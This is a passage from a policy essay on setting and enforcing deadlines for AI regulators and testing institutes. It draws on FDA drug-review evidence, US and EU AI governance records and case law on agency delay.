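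Agencies can also meet a deadline by analyzing a rule less thoroughly. US agencies usually estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule and compare it with alternatives. Atherley cites two studies that link faster rulemaking to weaker analysis of this kind, one by Shapiro and Morrall and one by Conover and Ellig on the interim final rules that carried out the Affordable Care Act. The rules Conover and Ellig studied were politically urgent as well as hurried, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the weaker analysis.

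The most closely argued evidence on quality comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States. Since 1992 the agency has agreed review dates with the drug industry in exchange for the authority to charge companies fees. It promised to decide 90% of new applications within ten months, and priority applications within six. No law required it to meet those dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008), so they were less binding than a statutory deadline. Average review times still fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, a much larger gain than anyone has found for rules. The fees probably account for part of it.

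Drug reviews avoid one problem that spoils comparisons of rules, because every application gets a deadline and Congress does not pick out the hard ones. Researchers can also check the quality of an approval years later by looking for signs that the drug proved dangerous, such as a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, or the drug's removal from the market.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter used these later events to test the effect of the dates. In his March 2008 study, 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, said the agency's own records had also missed some, and released the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures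 for 1993 to 2005: 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others.

After the correction, the gap remained but looked less certain. The rates of 15% and 5% represent about 13 of 88 drugs and 11 of 226. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference is 2 to 18 points. With so few bad outcomes, reclassifying four or five drugs can change the result substantially.

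Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, with a larger analysis of when decisions were made. They found that approvals piled up just before the review dates, and that these approvals were associated with more safety problems after the drugs reached the market. Their explanation is that a reviewer with an unresolved doubt in the ninth month can either ask the company for more data and miss the date, or approve the drug. Without the date, some of those doubts would have led to more questions.

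Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written to the journal about the first study. When the three reran the regressions with corrected data and plausible additional variables, the relationship between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

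Anything that makes a drug both slow to review and likely to cause trouble could be a confounder here. A drug with borderline trial results could reach the deadline because it was hard to review, and later receive a warning because of those same results, even if reviewers never rushed. The FDA's economists had an interest in this answer, but their objection is sound. Their result does not show that haste is harmless, though, because there were so few warnings and withdrawals that a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance.

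The evidence that approvals bunch before the deadline looks much stronger than the evidence that this bunching harms safety. In the abstract of their reply, the economists dispute the link with safety but do not mention the bunching. A recent review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the safety finding as suggesting "a potential link", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

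An AI testing institute with a fixed number of days per model will therefore probably finish many of its reports in the last few days. It is unproven that these reports would be worse, but they could be, because testers often need several attempts, with different prompts and tools, before a model shows what it can do. If they run out of time, they may miss a dangerous capability and report that they found none, and readers would have no way to tell.

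### How long a new rule takes

A legislature can avoid some of these problems by setting a deadline that the oversight body can meet, which requires estimating how long the work takes. *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (Haeder and Yackee, 2020) examines the time between a statute and the rules made under it, which can run to years. Among laws that required the Interior Department to make a rule, about half had led to a published proposal within one year and about 60% within four. Among laws that only permitted a rule, fewer than a fifth had done so after one year and about a quarter after four.

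These figures imply that the first year matters most. Of the required rules with no proposal after one year, only about a fifth had one three years later.

For a worked example, assume that an agency takes 19 months, or about 580 days, to get from the statute to its first proposal. That is slower than the typical commanded rule at Interior, where half the laws had a proposal inside a year, and much faster than the many that never got one. Atherley puts the average time from a proposal to a final rule at 500 to 600 days. The total is

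580 + 500 = 1,080 days, or 580 + 600 = 1,180 days,

which is roughly three years.

A body that has to write a typical new rule within one year will therefore miss the deadline. This would happen even if it published its proposal on the day the law passed, because the remaining steps take more than a year on average. A two-year deadline would leave between 130 and 230 days to produce the proposal, which is enough only for an agency that has already done much of the work. Atherley remarks that a surprising number of congressional deadlines require action within two years.

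The estimate has several weaknesses. Its two parts come from different sets of rules. The Interior data on proposals end in 1990, and the 19 months is an assumption chosen to fall between the quick and slow cases. A few very slow rules raise the average, so the typical rule is probably somewhat quicker. The estimate also leaves out the worst cases, the rules that agencies never finished. Agencies meet nearly half their deadlines, partly because some deadlines are generous and others require only a proposal, concern routine updates, or allow an interim final rule. Three years is still a fair starting point for a new and contested rule written through the full procedure, and most of an AI regulator's first rules would be of that kind.

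A testing institute's guidance should take much less time, because it does not have to hold up in court. CAISI's draft on measuring uplift is open for comment for about three months. The estimate on the right adds four to six months to write the draft and two to four months to revise it after comments close.

| Stage | New binding rule | Guidance document |
|---|---|---|
| From the law to a published draft | 19 months | 4 to 6 months |
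| From the draft to the final text | 16 to 20 months | 5 to 7 months |
| Total | about 3 years | 9 to 13 months |

Nobody has measured the guidance figures across many documents, and they are for an institute that already has staff. A body newly created by the charter first has to find a director, hire testers and rent computing power, which could easily add six months or a year.

How long an evaluation takes depends on whether the institute already has tests it trusts. If it does, and has access to the model, running the tests and writing a report should take weeks, perhaps one to three months for a careful job. Inventing a test takes far longer, as the twenty months for the DualChem benchmark suggest. If a charter set a single date for "evaluating chemical weapons risk", whether or not a test existed, the institute would probably meet the date by reusing an old one.

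### Choosing the dates

A tight deadline has advantages. It raises the task's priority, gives the body's supporters earlier grounds for complaint, and is more likely to fall before the next election. Agencies that miss tight deadlines may still finish sooner than agencies with comfortable ones, as the modest gain in Gersen and O'Connell's data suggests. A legislator who cares only about speed could reasonably set a deadline that nobody expects the body to meet.

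A missed deadline gives legislators little evidence that an agency is stalling if even a diligent agency would usually miss it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a diligent agency would meet a one-year deadline 10% of the time and a stalling agency 5% of the time, and that Congress initially thinks the two equally likely. After a miss, the probability that the agency is stalling is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, barely above the initial 50%. With a three-year deadline that the diligent agency would meet 60% of the time and the stalling one 15%, the probability of stalling after a miss is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.40), or 68%.

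A new AI body is especially vulnerable to this problem because it has no track record to help outsiders judge whether it missed its deadlines because it was slow or because it had too much work. Its opponents could cite the missed deadlines as a reason to close it, and its supporters would have no better evidence to offer in reply.

Drafters can get part of both benefits by setting a nonbinding goal and a hard deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) distinguishes nonbinding time frames from hard statutory deadlines, and says that where Congress sets neither, an agency must still act "within a reasonable time". A charter could set a goal of 12 months for the first guidance document and a hard deadline of 18 months. The goal would create pressure, and the body would owe an explanation if it missed the deadline.

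Long tasks also need intermediate deadlines. Atherley found more than 3,000 deadlines for final rules and only 667 for proposals, so Congress usually sets a date for the final rule and lets the agency decide when to propose it. That seems to be a mistake, since about 40% of the laws requiring the Interior Department to issue a rule still had no proposal after four years. A deadline for the first published draft would expose a stalled project a year or two earlier than a deadline for the final text. Based on the estimates above, a binding rule would be due for proposal at about 18 months and for completion at three years.

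However, each extra milestone takes staff time, and a body can meet the early ones with thin documents, as many agencies did with the AI plans the White House required. A good milestone is therefore a piece of the real work, such as the draft text or the list of tests, rather than a plan to do it.

Statutory deadlines usually run from the day the law takes effect, which suits a founding report or a first set of guidelines. Some deadlines recur, such as the Energy Department's review of certain efficiency standards every six years. A body that writes AI guidance needs a much shorter cycle, probably a year, because a document about testing chatbots was out of date once companies began to sell agents.

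Other deadlines depend on when an event happens. The FDA's review period begins when a company submits an application, and the Fish and Wildlife Service has to answer a petition to protect a species within a set time of receiving it. Agencies met 50.6% of the periodic and event-driven deadlines in Atherley's data, compared with 46.0% of the direct orders from Congress. Atherley attributes the small difference to direct orders being shorter and less predictable.

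A deadline triggered by an event suits model testing better than a calendar date, but the agency does not control how many events occur. WildEarth Guardians, an environmental group, sued the Fish and Wildlife Service so often over species deadlines that the service had to negotiate a settlement on which species to address first. Atherley considers this a success because outsiders did the supervising that Congress had no time for. But it also let litigants help set the service's priorities. If a charter required a report on every new AI model within 60 days, the institute would face dozens of overlapping deadlines, most of them for models that matter little.

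Whoever controls the event that starts a deadline can delay the deadline. If the period runs from the day the institute receives a model, a company can hand the model over late. If it runs from public release, the institute may have to report on a model it has never been able to examine properly. A charter can address this by setting one deadline that runs from the institute's request and another that runs from the model's arrival.

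With these points in mind, the drafter can give dates to the duty that requires the Director of the Center to test the ten most widely used models:

> The Director shall publish a list of the ten models within 60 days after this section takes effect and every six months after that. The Director shall publish a report on each listed model within 90 days after the Center obtains it. If the Center has not obtained a model within 30 days after asking for it, the Director shall publish the notice of refusal within 10 days. The Director may extend a report's deadline once, by no more than 60 days, by publishing the results so far and naming the unfinished tests.

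The list limits the number of deadlines to ten at the start, and later to the number of new models in each half-year. The 90-day deadline is meant for tests the Center already has, so a drafter should give any new test a separate deadline of 18 months or more, with a draft due partway. The extension is included because of the drug-review evidence. It lets a tester who is still unsure on day 89 publish what is known and keep working, instead of having to choose between a late report and a false all-clear. A Director could claim the extension every time, but anyone who compared the published reports would notice.

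## How deadlines for AI governance have fared

Governments have missed many of the deadlines that laws and orders set for AI work, though US agencies did much better in 2024, when the White House was pressing them. The evidence comes from US agencies organizing their own AI policy and from the European Union's introduction of the AI Act. Little of it concerns testing institutes, but any new AI body also has to name officials, write guidance and publish plans in its first years.

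### The first American requirements

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined three documents that bind federal agencies. President Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership, Executive Order 13859, directed agencies to promote AI research and plan how they would regulate AI. His December 2020 order on trustworthy AI, Executive Order 13960, set principles for the government's own use of AI and directed agencies to publish lists of their uses. The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020, required guidance for agencies, a job category for AI specialists and a center to help agencies adopt the technology.

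The researchers went through each document line by line and found 45 instructions that an office "shall" do something. They noted whether each instruction had a date. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that the office had done the work, and they resolved ambiguous wording in the agency's favor.

| Document | Instructions | Done | Not done by the deadline | Unknown |
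|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

According to the paper's abstract, the researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements, but the detailed figure is 27%. These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and correct two apparent errors. The text gives 11 as the number of requirements that agencies implemented, but the percentages fit only if the number is 12. The table's "implemented" and "not implemented" headings also seem to be swapped, because as printed they show agencies completing most of the Act's tasks, which contradicts the text.

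The 26 unknown cases matter more than either slip. The rate would be 84% if agencies had done all of that work without publishing it, and 27% if they had done none of it. Even a diligent agency would leave little public trace of following some instructions, such as one to "consider" AI as a research priority. The study is therefore weak evidence of what agencies did, though it is a good measure of what an outsider could check.

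In the two executive orders, instructions that set a date and asked for a specific document had a better record of implementation than the rest. Part of that difference may not be real, because a report with a due date is easier to find than evidence that someone considered an issue.

Agencies met none of the four dated requirements in the AI in Government Act. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, had to submit a plan for a new AI job category by May 2021. By July 2022 it had to create the category and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, and agencies had to post plans for following it by April 2022. OMB's delay made the agencies' deadline impossible to meet because they could not plan around guidance that had not been issued. Drafters can avoid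 this problem by setting the agencies' deadline a fixed period after the guidance is issued.

Agencies also finished a good deal of work late. A report on cloud computing for AI research and OMB's memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI both came out about 16 months after they were due.

Four tasks are too few to show that statutes do worse than executive orders. But they show that a statutory deadline does not guarantee that work will be finished on time, even for a memorandum or a staffing plan that nobody is likely to challenge in court.

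### Plans, lists and who had to publish them

OMB's late memorandum told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI regulation by May 2021. By November 2022, only five of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues examined had done so. The five included the Department of Health and Human Services, which named 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and four regulatory actions it planned to take, and the Energy Department, which wrote "None" in every section.

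The figure of 41 is an estimate, because neither the 2019 order nor the memorandum named the agencies covered. The order left a committee to decide that. The researchers asked a committee member for the list, got no answer, and compiled their own. Compliance was poor on any plausible list. Even if the order had covered only half of the 41, just a quarter of the covered agencies would have complied.

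The lists of AI uses due in March 2022 were often missing too. Of 220 agencies that the 2020 order seemed to cover, 76% had not published one. Many small agencies may have had nothing to report, and the order did not say whether they had to state that. But of 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 (47%) had not published a list either. Some published lists were incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security's list, for example, left out Customs and Border Protection's well-documented facial recognition system for travelers.

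Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise and committed leadership, which vague instructions made worse. They also suggest that agencies may put less effort into policies they do not expect to last. President Trump signed the trustworthy AI order six weeks before he left office, and it has the lowest rate of verified implementation of the three documents. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because the status of three-quarters of the order's instructions is unknown. The study also has no comparison group, and older agencies meet only about half of their statutory deadlines on subjects unrelated to AI.

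### Why agencies did better in 2024

In March 2024, an OMB memorandum issued under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave agencies 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer and 180 days to publish a plan for complying with the memorandum. That October, about four weeks after the plans were due, Stanford HAI found that 86% of large agencies had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI, compared with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order.

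The 86% includes eight agencies that filed within weeks after the deadline. Of the 35 agencies, 22 (63%) met the deadline. They were 19 of the 24 main departments and agencies and three of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees.

The two percentages also describe different groups. The earlier one covers 41 agencies, including 19 independent regulatory commissions, and the later one covers the largest agencies by staff. Both studies include the 15 cabinet departments. Three of these departments (Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs) had published the earlier plan by November 2022, a year and a half after it was due. All 15 had published the later plan within a month of its deadline. The improvement is therefore not a result of which agencies each study covered.

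Still, some of the gain probably comes from differences between the tasks. The 2019 order required regulators to set out their legal powers over other people's AI, which takes legal research and may alarm the industries concerned. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to explain how they would manage their own AI, which an official can do by describing committees and training.

The evidence for several other possible explanations is uneven. A standard template cannot explain the change, because OMB supplied one both times. Clearer rules about which agencies were covered may have helped. The 2024 memorandum used an existing statutory definition of "agency" and gave the 24 main agencies extra duties, so those agencies could not doubt that they were covered. But OMB did not say whether a sub-agency needed its own plan, and the Treasury complained that the government's definition of AI kept changing.

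The effect of central tracking is harder to assess. OMB told agencies to post their documents at a standard address on their websites, and the government website AI.gov collected them. This probably put pressure on agencies missing from the list. It also made documents easier to find, and since both studies counted only what researchers could find, some of the measured improvement may be due to easier searching. The central list included only 69 of the 266 agencies that Stanford HAI examined.

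Attention from senior officials best fits the pattern. Executive Order 14110 set up a White House council to see that agencies carried out AI policy on time. All 35 large agencies had the same memorandum, but 79% of the 24 main agencies met the deadline, compared with 27% of the others. The budget office has more authority over the finances of the 24, so its requests carry more weight with them. Similarly, after the first study came out in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted a list of their AI uses or a statement that they had none, and nearly all the late publishers known to the researchers were among the 24. The main agencies also have more lawyers and technical staff, so size could explain the pattern instead, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

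Some officials told Stanford HAI that they had given the Chief AI Officer's job to someone already in the agency because the 60-day deadline was tight and money was short. After the interviews, the researchers also worried about "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper but neglect their purpose. The deadline is only a partial excuse, because agencies had about a year's notice of the requirement.

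### What survived the end of Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 has the best record of any US AI policy if judged only by whether agencies did what it required. The Government Accountability Office selected 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. The White House said that agencies had met every deadline. Outside researchers found this harder to confirm because agencies did not publish all of their work.

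The new administration revoked the order in January 2025, after fifteen months, which ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The Chief AI Officers and the AI Safety Institute outlasted the order only because the administration chose to keep them.

The lists of AI uses had firmer protection because a 2022 statute, the Advancing American AI Act, already required agencies to publish them.

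The American record therefore gives drafters some reason to use both statutory and White House deadlines. Agencies delivered more, and sooner, for a White House that was monitoring them than for Congress, but the statutory duty was more secure when the administration changed. Even if a charter's deadlines are in statute, someone with authority over the body still has to check that they are met.

### Europe's national authorities

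The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its parts take effect on different dates. Some of those dates bind companies, and others bind the European Commission or the governments of the 27 member states.

| Task | Who had to act | Original date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the bodies that protect fundamental rights | Member states | November 2, 2024 | All 27 had done so by June 2026 |
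| Finish the code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Office and outside experts | May 2, 2025 | Published July 10, 2025 |
| Name national supervisors | Member states | August 2, 2025 | Nine of 27 had named both kinds by June 17, 2026 |
| Issue guidance on which systems are high-risk | Commission | February 2, 2026 | Missed |
| Comply with most high-risk rules | Companies and public bodies | August 2, 2026 | Legislators moved the date to December 2, 2027 |

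The Act requires every member state to name two kinds of supervisor, though a single body can do both jobs. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale or in use, and can order corrections and impose penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organizations that test and certify certain high-risk systems.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Some had announced a choice without making it law, and many had announced nothing. Six weeks after the deadline, the Irish government described Ireland as one of the few countries that were fully ready, according to Euronews (2025).

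The best dated count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. On June 17, 2026, ten months after the deadline, nine states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had named none. Three of the nine, Italy, Slovenia and Finland, named their authorities in laws that took effect between October 2025 and January 2026, so at most six of the 27 states met the deadline.

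No later source gives a comparable count, but several suggest progress since June. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 supervisory bodies in the 27 member states and three neighboring countries as of September 1. It includes bodies in Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which the June count put among the states that had appointed nobody, and classes only Bulgaria and Iceland as undefined. The list does not show how many states have named both kinds of authority, and some entries may be bodies that a government has chosen but not yet empowered. In Germany, the bill needed to put the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, in charge was still before parliament in June, but the regulator's *Single Point of Contact* describes the country's contact office for the Act as already in place. Probably more than nine states have finished by now, but the number is unlikely to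 be close to 27.

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* is less useful. It lists contact offices for eight countries, three of them awaiting a final national decision, and omits Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which are finished according to the June count.

It can be hard to tell whether a state has complied, as in Denmark's case. The June count lists Denmark as compliant because of a law that took effect on the day of the deadline. But in August 2026 the Danish digital ministry said that the work of naming supervisors was still under way, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government had introduced a bill to set up supervision, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Most likely, the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act then in force, and the lapsed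 bill dealt with the rest.

Meanwhile, on August 2, 2026, new duties took effect that require chatbots to tell users they are machines and publishers to label deepfakes. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said that a Dane who finds an unlabeled deepfake has no real way to complain. A director at the Danish business federation objected that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and need an authority to advise them. Companies' duties apply even if their supervisor is not in place on time, so companies can break the rules without consequence or spend money on the wrong way of following them.

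The same governments did much better at listing the bodies that protect fundamental rights. Those bodies, such as ombudsmen and equality commissions, mostly existed already, so a government only had to identify them. A market surveillance authority needs legal power to inspect and fine companies, which usually takes a new national law. States also had nine more months to finish the list before the June count, but that probably does not explain the gap between 27 and nine. Any charter that relies on other legislatures to act should allow for their elections and calendars.

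An authority can also be named before it is ready to work. In March 2026, national officials were struggling to coordinate authorities that differ in structure and capacity (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*).

### Late work and moved dates

The Commission's AI Office has been late too. It organized the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, which came out 69 days after its deadline and only 23 days before providers' duties under the Act began in August 2025. But the Act did not start the Commission's enforcement powers until a year later, which gave companies time to adapt, and legislators did not have to change any date for general-purpose models. The powers did not depend on anyone finishing other work first, and they took effect on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to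 change?* (2026) reported.

The Commission missed its deadline for guidance on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education and policing, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Act told the Commission to publish the guidance, with examples of what does and does not count as high-risk, by February 2, 2026, six months before most of the rules were due to apply.

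In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing AI Act rules due to apply on August 2, 2026. It argued that companies could not reasonably comply while the technical standards and guidance were unfinished and many states had no supervisor. Parliament approved the change on June 16, 2026 and the member states on June 29, less than five weeks before the rules were due to apply, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). Most of the rules for sensitive uses will now apply from December 2, 2027, a delay of sixteen months. For AI in regulated products, the date under negotiation in the spring was August 2, 2028, as reported in Signal AI's *Regulatory Watch Wednesday* (2026).

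The Commission missed its deadline for publishing the guidance, whereas the legislators openly voted to change a deadline they had set themselves, so a company that follows the new date is not late. Someone who measured compliance against today's law would therefore find no failure in the high-risk rules, while someone who used the 2024 law would count a sixteen-month delay and might blame the wrong institution. A useful record needs the original date, the current date and the name of whoever changed it.

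In Europe, though, the lateness helped cause the postponement. The Commission's main argument for moving the date was the shortage of standards, guidance and supervisors, and it was itself responsible for some of the missing work. Unlike other bodies, it could respond to its own delays by proposing a later date for everyone. The proposal may also have reduced the pressure to finish the guidance, since from November 2025 onward most people expected the rules to be delayed.

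There is still a good case for the postponement. Companies that have to comply before the standards exist must guess what the law requires, and a careful company may spend heavily on a wrong guess. The extra time also allows for better preparation. The Commission is now testing a template that public bodies and some companies will use to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights. Comments close on January 15, 2027, and the duty to use the template begins that December, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

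The case against the delay is that people refused a job or a school place by a faulty system wait sixteen months longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time gain nothing from their preparation. Unfinished work was probably not the only motive. A New York Times investigation, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that fears about Europe's competitiveness and limits on staff and money had slowed the Act. A legislature that wanted lighter rules could use the supervisors' lateness to justify postponing the existing ones.

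Legislators can reduce this problem by having each duty start a set period after the guidance it depends on is published. A final start date that applies even without the guidance would prevent a slow body from postponing the law indefinitely. The AI Act instead set fixed dates for both the guidance and the duties that depended on it, only six months apart.

### Newer dates from the White House

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 on state AI laws also set short deadlines. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, and she did so on January 9, 2026, a day early. She could do this alone with one memorandum. The Commerce Department had the harder job of reviewing the states' AI laws within 90 days and identifying the ones it considered too burdensome. The task force's prompt creation is therefore weak evidence about whether the order's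 other deadlines would be met.

The next test involves AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. On December 3 the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

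No statute backs these dates, but the president's staff are paying attention to them, which seems to have mattered most in 2024. Based on that experience, some document will probably appear on time. Its quality will be harder to judge in the 59 days between the announcement and the due date, and impossible to judge if the White House withholds the standards, as it did for at least some weeks with its framework for testing models.

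## Deciding what follows a missed deadline

Drafters who set deadlines in a charter also have to decide what happens when the body misses one. If they do not, a missed deadline in the United States has no automatic consequence. The body can still do the work late, because the Supreme Court assumes that a deadline does not end an agency's authority unless Congress clearly provides for that. This protects the public from losing the work altogether, but any pressure to finish has to come from something other than the threat of losing authority.

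### Publicity and reports to the legislature

The mildest consequence is embarrassment. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress can write to an agency about a late rule, and committees can question its head at a hearing or publish a report on the delay. Officials may also fear bad press or damage to their careers, as Wu notes, and some think it wrong to override Congress's priorities.

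These methods cost little, but they depend on someone noticing the delay, and Atherley observes that overworked committee staff track requests in no systematic way. Atherley proposes a public database in which agencies record exactly what Congress asked for and update the entry as they finish each step. For an AI body with only a few duties, one clause in the charter could do the same job:

> If the Director misses a deadline in this Act, the Director shall within 10 days publish a notice that names the duty, explains the delay, describes the work done so far and sets a new deadline. The Director shall send the notice to the committees of Congress that oversee the Center and publish an update every 60 days until the work is finished.

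The Director's explanation for a missed deadline will be self-serving, but outsiders can check parts of it. For instance, if the Director blames a company for withholding a model, the company can reply.

Publicizing a missed deadline works better on a testing institute than on most agencies, because an institute without legal powers depends on its reputation. Publicity works badly when overseers are content with the delay. For example, a committee controlled by the president's party may never hold a hearing on it.

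Congress can also fund more staff to clear a backlog or threaten to cut an agency's budget. The threat makes little sense for a small AI body that is late because it has too few testers, since a cut would delay its work further.

### What a court can order

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a person harmed by an agency's delay can ask a federal court to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court limited this right in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). An environmental group argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and the bureau's duty to balance many uses of the land left it a great deal of choice. Justice Scalia gave an agency's failure to issue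 a rule by a statutory deadline as a clear example of inaction that courts can remedy.

Small differences in wording therefore decide whether a suit is possible. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began reviewing its environmental procedures for offshore drilling, and more than six years later it had not finished. A court refused to order the department to finish because the law told agencies to "continue to review" their procedures but did not plainly require them to complete a review. A charter that told an AI body to "review" the kinds of harm it tests for would have the same weakness unless it also required the body to publish the result by a set date.

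When no statute sets a date, most courts decide whether a delay is unreasonable by weighing six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as the TRAC factors:

1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. Any timetable from Congress helps to show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when it affects health and welfare than when it affects only economic interests.
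4. The court should consider how an order would affect the agency's other priorities.
5. The court should consider whose interests the delay harms and how badly.
6. The court can find a delay unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith.

The length of the delay usually counts most, and courts often find more than two or three years unreasonable. In one case, a court found three years too long for a workplace rule on ethylene oxide, a dangerous gas, and gave the agency 30 days to propose one. But in the TRAC case itself, the court accepted a five-year delay over telephone charges because the agency assured it that it was now moving quickly. Even the stricter standard would do little for an AI institute's users, since an evaluation two years late describes a model most people have stopped using.

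Courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a statutory deadline. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Interior Department was late designating habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow. It blamed a backlog that built up while Congress had suspended spending on such work. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several western states, held that it had to order the department to act and had no discretion to refuse. Two other appeals courts take the same view.

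The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many of the cases against federal agencies, treats a missed deadline as only one factor to weigh. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drugs. The court still refused to order faster decisions for Barr, the company that sued, because that would have moved Barr to the front of the queue and everyone else back one place, with no gain to the public.

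*Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) argues that courts should take the strict approach because a balancing test lets judges replace Congress's priorities with their own. This is persuasive when the deadline was realistic, but less so when Congress itself made the deadline impossible to meet, as with the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process the Energy Department's license application and then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012, the department had about $25 million left for a process it expected to cost $14 million a month. The reasoning in *Barr* also applies to an AI institute with ten reports due at once, because an order to finish one would delay the others.

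Under either approach, a court can order an agency to act and set a new date, but it cannot dictate the content of the action. For example, a judge could make an institute publish an evaluation but could not ensure its quality. Judges can hold officials who defy an order in contempt, though Wu reports that fines for this are very rare.

These suits generally cannot enforce deadlines in executive orders, but most courts do enforce deadlines that agencies set in their own regulations, according to *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023). Leaders of an AI regulator who wanted to bind their successors could therefore set deadlines by rule, although those successors could repeal them. A testing institute that cannot make rules does not have this option.

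### Who could sue over a late model evaluation

Even when the law requires a discrete action by a date, a person needs standing to sue, meaning a concrete injury of their own. The Supreme Court does not accept a "generalized grievance", such as a citizen's wish that the government obey the law, so a person worried about dangerous AI models would probably lack standing. Losing money is usually enough, but few people lose money because an institute publishes a report late. Courts have also typically turned away members of Congress who sue the executive branch.

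A state that paid for its own tests because the institute's were late might sue, citing the cost as its injury. A researcher or a voter might rely on *FEC v. Akins* (1998), in which the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that a statute required to be public. *Akins* seems to offer outsiders the best route, but it would work only if the charter gave the public a clear right to the report.

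The next obstacle is the definition of "agency action", which covers rules, orders, licenses, sanctions, relief and their equivalents. A report on a model does not clearly fit any of these categories, so the government could argue that courts cannot compel one. Congress could remove this obstacle by writing a right to sue into the charter. The Clean Air Act, for example, allows "any person" to sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to perform a required duty. The plaintiff would still need standing, because the Constitution requires it.

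Drafters could give someone grounds to sue over a late report by making money depend on it. For example, they could bar federal agencies from buying a model until the institute has evaluated it, so that a developer losing sales during a delay could sue. But the developer would want a quick report, preferably a favorable one, and nobody would have an equally strong legal position to demand a careful one.

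Atherley also suggests an independent office that could sue agencies on Congress's behalf when they miss clear deadlines. Courts might not accept it, given how they have treated suits by legislators. For now, lawsuits are a realistic way to enforce a few binding rules at an AI regulator, whose rules affect identifiable people and companies, but a poor way to enforce an institute's testing schedule.

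### Why agencies meet more of the dates that courts set

According to Atherley, US agencies met nearly 80% of their judicial deadlines between 1995 and 2014, compared with 47% of their statutory ones. A judicial deadline is one that a court orders or approves in a settlement. The gap is weaker evidence that courts make deadlines work than it appears, because the two groups of deadlines are very different. Of just under 600 judicial deadlines, more than 500 applied to the EPA and the Interior Department. This table covers every office that had at least ten judicial deadlines.

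| Office | Judicial deadlines | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service (Interior) | 244 | 81% |
| Office of Air and Radiation (EPA) | 179 | 90% |
| Office of Water (EPA) | 67 | 87% |
| Office of Solid Waste and Emergency Response (EPA) | 31 | 94% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (Commerce) | 26 | 46% |
| Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (Energy) | 13 | 92% |

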